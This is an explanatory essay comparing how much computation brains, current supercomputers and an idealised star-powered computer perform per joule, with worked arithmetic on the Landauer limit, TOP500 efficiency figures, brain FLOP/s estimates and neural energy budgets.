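# Comparing the computation per joule of brains and of computers at the limits of physics

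## Operations, energy and power, with a first worked comparison

The energy efficiency of computation is the amount of computing a physical system does per unit of energy. Engineers use it to compare computers, but it also applies to anything else that processes information, including the human brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while the fastest supercomputer of 2026 needs about 42 million watts. Physicists have also calculated limits on this efficiency. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that discarding information always releases a minimum amount of heat, and in 2000 Seth Lloyd calculated the most that one kilogram of matter could compute, in a hypothetical machine he called the "ultimate laptop".

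Physical limits on computation come up in discussions of how intelligent a machine could become, because they allow machines that process vastly more bits per second than a brain. These machines would also use vastly more power, in some cases the whole output of a star. A higher speed can therefore reflect greater efficiency, greater power use, or both. Dividing speed by power gives computation per joule, which measures efficiency alone. By this measure, only some of the machines still outperform the brain.

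### Units of computation and of energy

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a 0 or a 1. A logical operation is one elementary step on one or a few bits. For example, NOT turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, and AND takes two bits and gives a 1 only if both are 1. Digital computers do everything else by combining steps like these.

Some steps lose information. A 1 coming out of NOT means that a 0 went in, but a 0 coming out of AND could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Bit erasure is the clearest example, because it resets a bit so that nobody can recover its earlier value. The second law of thermodynamics implies that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), and ln 2 is about 0.693. This minimum is called the Landauer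 limit. It is proportional to temperature, so an ideal machine in colder surroundings can erase more bits with the same energy.

Makers of large computers count in a bigger unit, the floating-point operation, or FLOP. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Scientific computing mostly uses 64 bits for each number, while AI chips often use 16, 8 or even 4. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise, but each operation takes less circuitry and energy.

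One FLOP contains many logical operations, so figures in bits and figures in FLOPs should not be ranked together without conversion. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a paper on how much machine cognition a civilisation's energy could support, Sharma (2026) lists both kinds of figure in one table and warns that the comparison is only qualitative. An ideal machine at 300 K could erase 3.48×10²⁰ bits with one joule, but it could perform far fewer FLOPs if each involved many erasures.

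The joule is the standard unit of energy. Lifting an apple by one metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and its unit, the watt, is one joule per second. A brain running at 20 watts uses 20 joules every second, or about 1.7 million joules a day.

These units give two ways to describe a computer's performance. Its raw rate is the number of operations or bits it processes per second, whatever energy that takes. Its operations per joule are the raw rate divided by the power:

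operations per second ÷ joules per second = operations per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing operations per second by watts gives operations per joule. UNIVAC I, an American computer of the early 1950s, performed 1,905 operations per second on 125,000 watts, which is 0.015 operations per joule, or about 66 joules per operation. Conversely, Sharma multiplies the power available for computing by the hardware's operations per joule to get the total rate that a civilisation could sustain. A high rate can come from efficient hardware or from a large supply of energy, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

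The numbers in this field are so large that writers usually compare them by orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. A million is three orders of magnitude above a thousand. Dividing one number by another means subtracting their orders, so if one machine is 10²² times as fast as another and uses 10¹⁵ times the power, its computation per joule is about seven orders of magnitude higher.

### A computer around the Sun against all human brains

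*The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, a post on two online forums, compares an ideal computer that runs on sunlight with the brains of all living humans. The comparison is simple enough to check line by line.

The computer gets its energy from a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures all of its light. The Sun gives out 3.83×10²⁶ watts. Even an ideal engine cannot turn all of that into useful work. The share it can use, the Carnot efficiency, depends on the temperatures of the hot source and the cold surroundings:

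usable share = 1 − 2.73 ÷ 5,780 = 0.9995

Here 5,780 K is the temperature of the Sun's surface, and 2.73 K is the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills all of space. Almost nothing goes to waste at this step. The computer then spends the energy on erasing bits, each at the Landauer limit for 2.73 K:

energy per bit = 1.38×10⁻²³ × 2.73 × 0.693 = 2.61×10⁻²³ joules

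Dividing the usable power by the energy per bit gives 1.47×10⁴⁹ bits per second.

That figure assumes that the machine could stay at 2.73 K while shedding the heat of a whole star. This is doubtful, because *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) finds that the best use of a given mass of material is generally a very small and hot sphere. The figure also assumes that every step erases a bit. After readers objected that computers can in principle avoid this, the author added a note to the post, which now presents the number as a lower bound.

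On the human side, the post counts synaptic events. A synapse is a connection between two neurons, and a synaptic event is the arrival of one signal at one synapse. The calculation assumes 2.5×10¹⁴ synapses in each brain, 500 events per second at each synapse, and 8.07 billion people:

2.5×10¹⁴ × 500 × 8.07×10⁹ = 1.01×10²⁷ events per second

The figure of 500 signals per second is a neuron's maximum rate, set by the pause of about 2 milliseconds it needs between signals. Real neurons mostly fire far less often, and *More than MACs* (2025) uses an average of 0.7 signals per second. The post also treats one synaptic event as one bit, a convention that is not based on measurement.

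On these figures, the solar computer is about 1.5×10²² times as fast as humanity. The post rounds this to 22 orders of magnitude and concludes that the limit of computation, "and therefore intelligence", is far above all humans combined.

One reader accepted the conclusion but suggested also looking at efficiency, for example by normalising for power consumption. The reader also pointed to Lloyd's ultimate laptop and to Robert Freitas's "sentience quotient", an older attempt to put brains and machines on one scale. Nobody in the discussion divided computation by power consumption.

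The comparison needs only one more number, the total power of all human brains. At 20 watts per brain, 8.07 billion brains draw 1.61×10¹¹ watts, or 161 gigawatts. The Sun gives out about 2.4×10¹⁵ times as much.

| | Raw rate (bits or synaptic events per second) | Power (watts) | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar computer at 2.73 K | 1.47×10⁴⁹ | 3.83×10²⁶ | 3.8×10²² |
| All human brains | 1.01×10²⁷ | 1.61×10¹¹ | 6.3×10¹⁵ |
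| Ratio | 1.5×10²² | 2.4×10¹⁵ | 6×10⁶ |

The division removes 15 of the 22 orders of magnitude, but the solar computer still does about six million times as much computation per joule as a brain.

The result doesn't depend on the Sun's brightness or the size of the human population. Twice as many people would process twice as many synaptic events on twice the power, and a brighter star would speed up the computer in proportion to its light. The last column of the table therefore compares one brain with one ideal machine of any size. Such a machine would need only about 26 kilowatts to match the raw rate of all humanity, based on the post's figures. Most of the 22 orders of magnitude in the original comparison come from the difference in power, since the machine runs on a star's output and the brains run on 161 gigawatts.

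Temperature is one of the two parts of the remaining factor of six million. A brain works at about 310 K and the imagined computer at 2.73 K. Since the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, each erasure needs about 114 times less energy in the colder computer. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) notes that a large, cold sphere gains twice when it computes, because it extracts more usable energy from the starlight and needs less energy for each operation. The factor of 114 comes from the second gain. The first is tiny here, because an ideal engine with surroundings at 310 K could already use about 95 per cent of the Sun's output, so going down to 2.73 K adds only some 6 per cent.

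If the computer runs at body temperature, like the brain, its lead per joule is a factor of about 54,000. This is the ratio of the energy a brain spends on one synaptic event to the Landauer limit for one erasure at that temperature, if every synapse really has 500 events per second. The lead at 2.73 K is 114 times as large, so readers who doubt that a machine could run that cold can use the 54,000 figure instead.

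The assumed firing rate of 500 events per second favours the brain. At 0.7 events per second, humanity's rate of operations falls by a factor of about 700, and the machine's lead grows by the same factor on both measures, to about 10²⁵ in speed and 4×10⁹ per joule. An error in counting the brain's operations changes both leads by the same factor, so it does not affect the 15 orders of magnitude between them, which depend only on power.

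The gap also depends on which energy is counted. The 20 watts cover only the brain, not the rest of the body or the farms, houses and vehicles that keep people alive. Sharma puts humanity's primary energy use at about 2.0×10¹³ watts, around 124 times the power of all human brains. The accounting boundary determines which energy counts towards the computation. If it included the whole human economy, the solar computer's lead per joule would rise from a factor of six million to about 760 million. That boundary is too wide for most purposes, since people use energy for much besides thinking. For the solar computer, the calculation counts all of the Sun's light but none of the energy needed to build the sphere.

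### When the division reverses a ranking

The solar computer kept its place because its lead in speed was larger than its lead in power. The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let systems A and B have raw rates R_A and R_B and powers P_A and P_B. Then:

(R_A ÷ P_A) ÷ (R_B ÷ P_B) = (R_A ÷ R_B) ÷ (P_A ÷ P_B)

The left side is A's operations per joule divided by B's. The right side is A's advantage in rate divided by its advantage in power. If the result is below 1, A does less with each joule than B does, and this happens exactly when the power advantage is larger than the rate advantage. So A leads on raw rate and trails per joule when

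P_A ÷ P_B > R_A ÷ R_B > 1

If the two ratios are equal, A and B do the same amount of computation per joule. This happens when A is many copies of B. For example, a thousand identical computers do a thousand times as much computation as one, using a thousand times the power.

The solar computer performs 1.5×10²² times as many operations per second as humanity and uses 2.4×10¹⁵ times as much power, so it does more than six million times as many operations per joule. On the post's figures, a real machine could use a million times the Landauer limit at 2.73 K for every bit and still do more per joule than the brain.

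### Brains and supercomputers

Existing machines are much further from the ideal. TOP500 (2026) ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners submit results, using High Performance Linpack, a benchmark that solves a very large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, leads the newest list, published on 16 November 2026, with 2.198×10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

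A companion list, the Green500, ranks the same computers by their speed on this benchmark per watt of electrical power. The unit is gigaflops per watt, which is the same as billions of FLOPs per joule. In TOP500's June 2026 edition, LineShine ranks first in speed and 50th in efficiency.

The fastest supercomputer, LineShine, does less computation per joule than the second fastest, the American machine El Capitan. LineShine is 1.22 times as fast but draws 1.42 times the power, so it performs 52.1 billion FLOPs per joule, compared with El Capitan's 60.9 billion. Both machines ran the same benchmark at the same precision, so uncertainty about what counts as an operation does not explain the difference here.

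KAIROS, a small machine in Toulouse, leads the Green500 with 73.3 billion FLOPs per joule but ranks around 445th on speed, with 3.05×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Its published figures are not quite consistent, since dividing its speed by its listed power of 46 kilowatts gives only 66 billion FLOPs per joule. The figures for the second and third machines on the list have similar mismatches. Even at the lower figure, KAIROS does more computation per joule than LineShine.

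According to TOP500's notes on the June list, a machine's efficiency ranking depends on its technology and hardly on its size, although efficiency tends to fall slightly as a system grows. Real computers therefore depart a little from the rule that a thousand copies do a thousand times the work on a thousand times the power. The top three machines share one design and are supposed to illustrate this decline, but they do so only partly, because Levante's GPU extension in Germany, ranked third, is smaller than ROMEO-2025 in France, ranked second.

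Comparing a brain with a computer requires an estimate of the brain's performance in FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, though neuroscientists disagree about how much neuronal detail a computer would have to reproduce. Recent work such as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses this figure. It is an estimate of the computation a computer would need to do in the brain's place, and does not imply that neurons perform arithmetic. Dividing it by the brain's power consumption of 20 watts gives 5×10¹³ FLOPs per joule.

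*China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, a Tom's Hardware article on the November 2026 list, gives the speed and power of all five machines that reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The table compares them with this estimate of the brain.

| Machine | Raw rate (FLOP/s) | Power (MW) | FLOPs per joule | Rate, as a multiple of the brain's | Power, as a multiple of the brain's | Brain's lead per joule |
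|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.20×10¹⁸ | 42.22 | 5.2×10¹⁰ | 2,200 | 2.1 million | 960 |
| El Capitan | 1.81×10¹⁸ | 29.69 | 6.1×10¹⁰ | 1,800 | 1.5 million | 820 |
| Frontier | 1.35×10¹⁸ | 24.61 | 5.5×10¹⁰ | 1,350 | 1.2 million | 910 |
| Aurora | 1.01×10¹⁸ | 38.70 | 2.6×10¹⁰ | 1,010 | 1.9 million | 1,900 |
| JUPITER Booster | 1.00×10¹⁸ | 15.79 | 6.3×10¹⁰ | 1,000 | 0.8 million | 790 |

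All five computers perform more operations per second than the brain but fewer per joule. LineShine is about 2,200 times as fast as one brain, but it draws 42 megawatts, 2.1 million times the brain's power, so the brain performs roughly 960 times as many operations per joule. Matching LineShine's speed would take about 2,200 brains, which would draw 44 kilowatts, about as much as KAIROS.

The comparison also depends on which power use is counted. Power figures for computers often leave out the cooling of the building. Sharma estimates that a typical data centre, including cooling and power conversion, draws 1.2 to 1.5 times as much power as its computers alone. If LineShine's 42 megawatts leave out that overhead, multiplying by 1.3 to include it would raise the brain's lead from 960 to about 1,250. Counting part of the power used by the body that feeds and cools the brain would lower the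 lead again.

The choice of benchmark also changes the result. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine reaches 7.92×10¹⁸ FLOP/s on a test that allows lower precision for part of the work, 3.6 times its standard score. El Capitan takes first place on that test with 16.7×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 9.2 times its standard score. On HPCG, a benchmark closer to programs that spend much of their time moving data around, LineShine reaches 2.2×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of its standard score. Assuming that LineShine draws 42 megawatts in all three tests, the brain's lead per joule is about 270 times on the low-precision test, 960 times on the standard one and 96,000 times on HPCG. LineShine has a higher raw rate than the brain on all three tests, so the ranking still reverses when energy is counted.

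Earlier comparisons also put the brain ahead. In 2023 the fastest machine was Frontier, which then ran at 1.19×10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 22.7 megawatts. Ulmann (2023), in *Analog Computing for the 21st Century*, compared it with a brain running at 3.8×10¹⁶ FLOP/s on 20 watts, which gives the brain about 36,000 times as many FLOP per joule. Replacing only the brain's FLOP/s estimate with Carlsmith's reduces that ratio to about 950.

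The efficiency of the fastest supercomputer has hardly changed since then. LineShine, now the fastest on the list, is 84 per cent faster than Frontier was in 2023 but draws 86 per cent more power, so it does about as much computation per joule as Frontier did three years earlier. Other machines, including El Capitan and KAIROS, have improved on Frontier's efficiency by tens of per cent, which is small next to a gap of several hundredfold.

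The reversal holds for any estimate of the brain's computation between about 10¹² and 2.2×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which includes all of Carlsmith's plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The lower bound is the rate LineShine's technology would deliver on the brain's 20 watts, so above it the brain does more per joule. The upper bound is LineShine's own raw rate, so below it LineShine is faster overall. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range the brain does about ten times as much per joule as LineShine, and at the top about 96,000 times as much.

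The reversal is less certain for a slower machine such as KAIROS, which is only three times as fast as a brain worth 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Sharma's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which would put the brain ahead of KAIROS on both measures, with no reversal. The brain could also be ahead of LineShine on both measures if its detailed chemistry matters a great deal. Carlsmith considers it unlikely, at less than 10 per cent, that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, but that leaves some probability for values between 2.2×10¹⁸ and 10²¹, where the brain would also be faster than LineShine.

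## Estimating how much a brain computes per joule

The comparison with the solar computer above counted synaptic events, at 6.3×10¹⁵ per joule, while the comparison with supercomputers counted FLOPs, at 5×10¹³ per joule. Neither figure comes from measuring a whole brain, and other reasonable ways of counting give very different results. The result also depends on what share of the brain's energy is counted, but much less than it depends on the unit.

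### What to count

Neurons signal to each other mainly through spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre called the axon to the synapses at its ends. At a synapse, a spike can trigger the release of chemicals that slightly raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. If that neuron's voltage passes a threshold, it sends a spike of its own.

A count of synaptic events includes each spike once at every synapse it reaches. With 2.5×10¹⁴ synapses and a round average of one spike per second, a brain has 2.5×10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, or 1.3×10¹³ per joule. The number of synapses is uncertain. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses a density of 700 million per cubic millimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which multiplied by the volume of the cortex gives 3.3×10¹⁴ synapses there alone. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*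 (Merkle, 1989) assumes 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Many spikes reach a synapse without making it release anything. Lennie assumes that half of them fail like this, so counting only the successful ones would halve the total.

Another option is to count the information that spikes carry. Experimenters show an animal the same stimulus many times, separate the part of a neuron's response that follows the stimulus from the part that varies at random, and calculate how many bits the neuron conveys. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a typical result of about 2 bits per spike, across many species and firing rates. If the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons each fired once per second, they would send 1.7×10¹¹ bits per second, or 8.6×10⁹ bits per joule. This is about 1,500 times lower than the number of synaptic events per joule, because it counts each spike once instead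 of at thousands of synapses.

Two other calculations give similar totals. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, uses a simple mathematical model of a neuron that loses about one bit per spike, and gets 10¹¹ bits per second for the brain. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, estimate more than 7 bits per second for each neuron, or about 1.3×10¹¹ for the 19 billion neurons of the cortex. All three totals are sums over neurons, but neurons often carry overlapping information, so the brain as a whole probably transmits less.

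Estimates based on a person's behaviour are far lower than those based on the activity of neurons. Zheng and Meister estimate how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and treat variations that make no difference to the task as noise. For example, a fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspects the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. The other activities that Zheng and Meister review range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30 to 50 for recognising objects.

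At 10 bits per second and 20 watts, a brain produces half a bit per joule. This figure measures output and leaves out nearly all the processing behind it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder does not. Similarly, a chess program may examine a billion positions before choosing one of 32 legal moves, but its choice conveys only five bits.

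One objection to the figure of 10 bits per second is that people may absorb much more without being aware of it. In reply, Zheng and Meister cite experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Even if the kittens learned the new range of angles perfectly, they would have gained only about 2 bits. This reply is about what the brain retains, and Zheng and Meister agree that the brain handles sensory signals much faster, since the 6 million colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. They also estimate that a single neuron in the cortex sends about 10 bits per second, the same as the figure for a whole person.

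Behavioural output is therefore a poor measure to compare with the solar computer's 10⁴⁹ bits per second, which includes every internal step. It is suitable for comparing a brain with a machine doing the same task, if the machine's useful output is counted the same way.

### Carlsmith's four methods

For the FLOP/s estimate, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

The mechanistic method counts the arithmetic needed to run a model of the brain's parts that is detailed enough to reproduce the brain's performance. Carlsmith uses this method to get a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 5×10¹¹ to 5×10¹⁵ FLOPs per joule. The estimate depends heavily on how detailed the model is. According to Sandberg, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOPs per simulated millisecond. A simplified model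 by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13. Running one copy per neuron for 86 billion neurons takes 1.0×10¹⁷ FLOP/s with the Hodgkin–Huxley model and 1.1×10¹⁵ with Izhikevich's. If every synapse needed its own copy of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, at 8,000 synapses per neuron, the total would be about 8×10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith sees arguments for numbers both above and below the mechanistic range, and finds those for lower numbers stronger.

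The functional method estimates the computation done by a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. Merkle applied it to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which sends its output through about a million nerve fibres. Merkle assumes that computing the signal on each fibre takes 100 additions, 100 times a second, which makes 10¹⁰ additions per second for the retina. The brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so it would perform 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

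Carlsmith gives this method less weight, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and it is unclear how much computation it would take to fully replace a retina. Some newer artificial neural network models of retinal neurons point to numbers above the mechanistic range, but Carlsmith treats them as very weak evidence. Estimates scaled up from the visual cortex weakly support the view that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

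The limit method starts from the brain's power use of 20 watts, which at body temperature allows at most 6.7×10²¹ bit erasures per second under the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, considers it very unlikely that a computer would need more than one FLOP to replace what the brain does with each erasure. This gives an upper bound of roughly 10²² FLOP/s on the computing power needed to match the brain. Riedel expects the true number to be much lower, because most of the brain's heat comes from processes unrelated to computing. Carlsmith also thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the bound, but does not consider the argument conclusive. The method cannot be used to estimate the brain's efficiency, because it assumes how much energy each operation takes, so dividing its answer by 20 watts only gives back the Landauer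 limit.

The communication method estimates the brain's computation from the amount of information that moves between its parts. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly, to encourage further work, and does not endorse a range. Sandberg cites a related estimate by the research group AI Impacts, which compares brains and computers by how many network links their signals cross per second. The estimate for the brain is around 10¹⁴ links per second.

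Carlsmith's overall judgement that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough is a personal degree of confidence. Carlsmith warns that the experts were not a representative sample, and that the way they were found may have favoured people who expect low numbers. There are also few ways in neuroscience to check such estimates. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

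None of the four methods finds the minimum FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks, because the most efficient program for a task may work very differently from a brain. This makes FLOPs per joule an odd measure of the brain itself. If programmers found a way to do the same tasks with a tenth of the arithmetic, the brain's estimated FLOPs per joule would fall tenfold, even though the brain hadn't changed.

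### Krauss's 10 terawatts

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer as capable as a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10¹³ watts), within a factor of two of humanity's total power consumption. He estimated that the brain uses 10 watts, which would make it 10¹² times as efficient. Computers would have to double in efficiency about 40 times to match the brain, which would take 120 years at one doubling every three years.

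Krauss did not say how many operations the brain performs, so Sandberg worked backwards from the 10 terawatts. Computers at the time used an average of about 25 billionths of a joule per operation. At that rate, 10 terawatts is enough for 4×10²⁰ operations per second, which is more than most estimates of the brain's capacity. Sandberg objects that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

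At the same energy per operation, Carlsmith's range implies that a computer matching the brain would need 250 kilowatts if the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ operations per second, 25 megawatts at 10¹⁵, and 2.5 gigawatts at 10¹⁷. *You're a Dim Bulb* (Zimmer, 2006) reports the bioengineer Kwabena Boahen's claim that the brain performs 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second on 10 watts and that an equally powerful computer would need one gigawatt. Krauss's figure is 10,000 times higher than Boahen's, even though computers became more efficient between the two estimates.

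Sandberg also tests the 10-terawatt figure against what computers could already do. A graphics processor of that time drew about 100 watts. If a whole mind needed 10 terawatts, the processor could do only one part in 10¹¹ of a brain's computation, yet such processors could already transcribe speech fairly well. Speech recognition is a small part of what a brain does, but surely more than one part in 10¹¹.

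The same warning applies to the brain's 960-fold lead over LineShine, which assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A factor of 960 is about 10 doublings, compared with Krauss's 40. Some of the difference comes from better hardware since 2015, but most comes from the lower operation count assumed for the brain.

### How often neurons can afford to fire

Researchers can also work backward from the brain's energy use to the number of operations it performs. Each spike uses energy because charged atoms flow through the neuron's membrane and the cell must pump them back. If researchers can measure the energy used per spike, they can divide the brain's power consumption by it to get an upper limit on the number of spikes per second.

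Merkle calculated that a nerve impulse uses about 5×10⁻¹⁵ joules for each millimetre it travels along an insulated fibre. If there is one synapse per millimetre, this is also the energy per synaptic event. Sandberg reports a calculation by Karlheinz Meier that gives 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each transmission across a synapse. Lennie estimated that one spike in a human cortical neuron uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. At about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per molecule, that is 2.4×10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike. Lennie's average neuron has 17,500 synapses, so each synaptic event uses about 1.4×10⁻¹⁴ joules.

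The three estimates are within a factor of three of each other and correspond to between 7×10¹³ and 2×10¹⁴ synaptic events per joule, if only the energy of the signals themselves counts. The solar-computer comparison assumes 500 events per second at every synapse, which leaves 1.6×10⁻¹⁶ joules per event even if all of the brain's energy goes to them. That is about 30 times less than the lowest of the three estimates of energy per event.

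Lennie used the energy consumed by a spike to estimate how often cortical neurons can fire on average. After subtracting the energy the cortex needs for other purposes, the remainder supports only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. Assuming less energy per spike or more available energy wherever the numbers are uncertain raises this to 0.94. On Lennie's best estimates, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body. At 500 spikes per second, cortical spikes alone would use about 2.3 kilowatts.

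Later work has somewhat lowered the estimated energy per spike. Older energy budgets estimated the energy of the electrical pulse from measurements on squid, whose nerve fibres let in four times the minimum amount of sodium. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) uses newer measurements showing that neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only 24 per cent more than the minimum. Applying that correction to Lennie's budget raises the firing rate that the available energy can sustain from 0.16 to a little over 0.2 spikes per second.

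Other authors use higher rates. Howarth and colleagues assume 4 spikes per second for rat cortex, where a spike uses less than a third as much energy as in a human. Zheng and Meister cite Lennie for an average of "a few spikes per second", although Lennie's best estimate is 0.16. At that rate and 2 bits per spike, a cortical neuron would send about a third of a bit per second instead of 10 bits. Recordings from living brains may also overstate the average, because electrodes detect active neurons more easily than silent ones. Rates differ between regions too. For the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, Howarth and colleagues use 3 spikes per second for the small granule cells and 50 for the large Purkinje cells.

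One spike per second is therefore a fairly generous round number for the cortex's average firing rate. Using it instead of 500 raises the solar computer's lead in computation per joule from about 6×10⁶ to about 3×10⁹. At 0.16 spikes per second, the lead would be about 2×10¹⁰.

### Where the 20 watts go

The brain's power consumption is much better known than its operation count. Brains run almost entirely on glucose, and Lennie cites a median consumption of 77 milligrams per minute in young adults. Each gram releases about 15,600 joules when the body breaks it down with oxygen:

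0.077 × 15,600 ÷ 60 = 20 joules per second

The brain's 20 watts is about a fifth of the power the body uses at rest. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives 17 watts, and Merkle gives 25, of which he treats 10 as usable for computation. Cells lose some of the energy as heat while converting glucose into ATP. If each glucose molecule yields 30 ATP molecules, about 13 of the 20 watts reach the cell's machinery as ATP, so the same activity has a lower figure in watts of ATP than in watts of glucose.

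Neuroscientists usually divide the brain's energy use between signalling and upkeep. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) set out the standard budget for signalling, using data from rodents. Spikes used 47 per cent of the signalling energy in grey matter, the tissue that contains the bodies of neurons and most of their synapses. The effects of spikes on the receiving neurons used another 34 per cent. The resting potential, the voltage a neuron must maintain to be ready to fire, accounted for 13 per cent, and recycling glutamate, the main chemical messenger, accounted for 3 per cent.

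Howarth and colleagues used the lower energy per spike found in mammals, which reduced the share of energy for spikes to 21 per cent and raised the share for receiving neurons to 50 per cent. These shares may change again, because *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a recent review, cites evidence that energy budgets have underestimated the energy synapses use to recycle the tiny sacs that store their chemicals.

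Upkeep includes replacing the cell's own parts. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked one process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how much less oxygen the tissue used. Rebuilding the two main components of the cell's internal skeleton accounted for 25 and 22 per cent of oxygen use, and making fats for 18 per cent. Making proteins used little oxygen.

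Estimates of the total share of the brain's energy used for signalling vary widely. Engl and colleagues put it at about half, and *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* puts it at about four fifths. Jamadar and colleagues report 70 per cent in grey matter but only 18 per cent in white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance fibres. Lennie's energy budget for the human cortex assigns only 13 per cent directly to spikes, and another 38 per cent to resting potentials.

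Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Howarth and colleagues count the energy used for resting potentials as signalling, while Jamadar and colleagues count it as upkeep. Either choice is defensible, because a resting neuron sends no signals but could not fire without its resting potential. An idle computer similarly uses power to stay ready for work.

### Charging only part of the energy

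If signalling takes half of the brain's energy, counting only that half reduces the power from 20 watts to 10 and doubles every figure for the brain's operations per joule. The solar computer's lead at one spike per second falls from a factor of 3×10⁹ to 1.5×10⁹, and the brain's lead over LineShine rises from a factor of 960 to about 1,900. Counting only the energy used directly by spikes, which Lennie puts at 13 per cent, would leave 2.6 watts and multiply the brain's original figures by nearly eight. A fair comparison would then have to make similar deductions for the computer, whose power figure includes current that leaks through idle circuits.

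Levy and Calvert go further and divide signalling into computation and communication. Communication includes sending spikes along axons and releasing chemicals at synapses. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, a preprint of their study, assigns 0.1 watts of ATP to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. The published version, *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021), keeps this ratio. Their first version, from 2020, had 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20, so their estimate for computation halved within a year.

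Counting only 0.1 watts of the brain's power instead of 20 would make it look 200 times as efficient. Leaving out communication is hard to justify in a comparison with computers, which also spend much of their energy on moving data and whose power figures include it. It is also unclear whether communication is separate from the brain's computing. Merkle chose the movement of a nerve impulse as the basic operation to count, reasoning that a brain could not compute if signals did not get from one synapse to the next. Under Levy and Calvert's definition, that operation is entirely communication.

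Another approach is to count only the extra energy that a task requires. Jamadar and colleagues conclude from a review of brain-imaging studies that goal-directed thinking uses only about 5 per cent more energy than rest. In many of these studies, researchers inject volunteers with a radioactive form of glucose that becomes trapped in active cells, where a scanner can detect it. *The restless brain* likewise reports that the increase is often below 5 per cent. Local changes can be much larger. Lennie cites studies in which glucose use in the visual cortex rose by about 50 per cent when people viewed a rich flickering pattern, compared with being in darkness or having their eyes closed. During a demanding task, however, some other regions become less active, which keeps the total nearly constant.

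If a task accounts for 5 per cent of the brain's 20 watts, it uses one extra watt. A person who produces 10 bits per second during the task then achieves 10 bits per joule if we count only that watt, or half a bit per joule if we count all 20. Counting only the extra watt is a reasonable way to estimate the energy used by one more hour of concentration in a person who would be awake anyway. But the other 19 watts also support thinking, because the resting brain still processes signals and consolidates memories, and its constant activity lets it respond quickly when a task begins.

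The table below shows how much these choices matter. It uses one spike per second, Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and an even split between signalling and upkeep. The figures for 0.1 watts are upper bounds, because they divide the whole brain's operations by the energy for computation in the cortex alone. The last column gives the uncertainty within each unit as the range of the realistic estimates above, which for FLOPs is Carlsmith's plausible range. Counting 0.1 watts instead of 20 raises a result by 2.3 orders of magnitude, while changing the unit can change it by 14.

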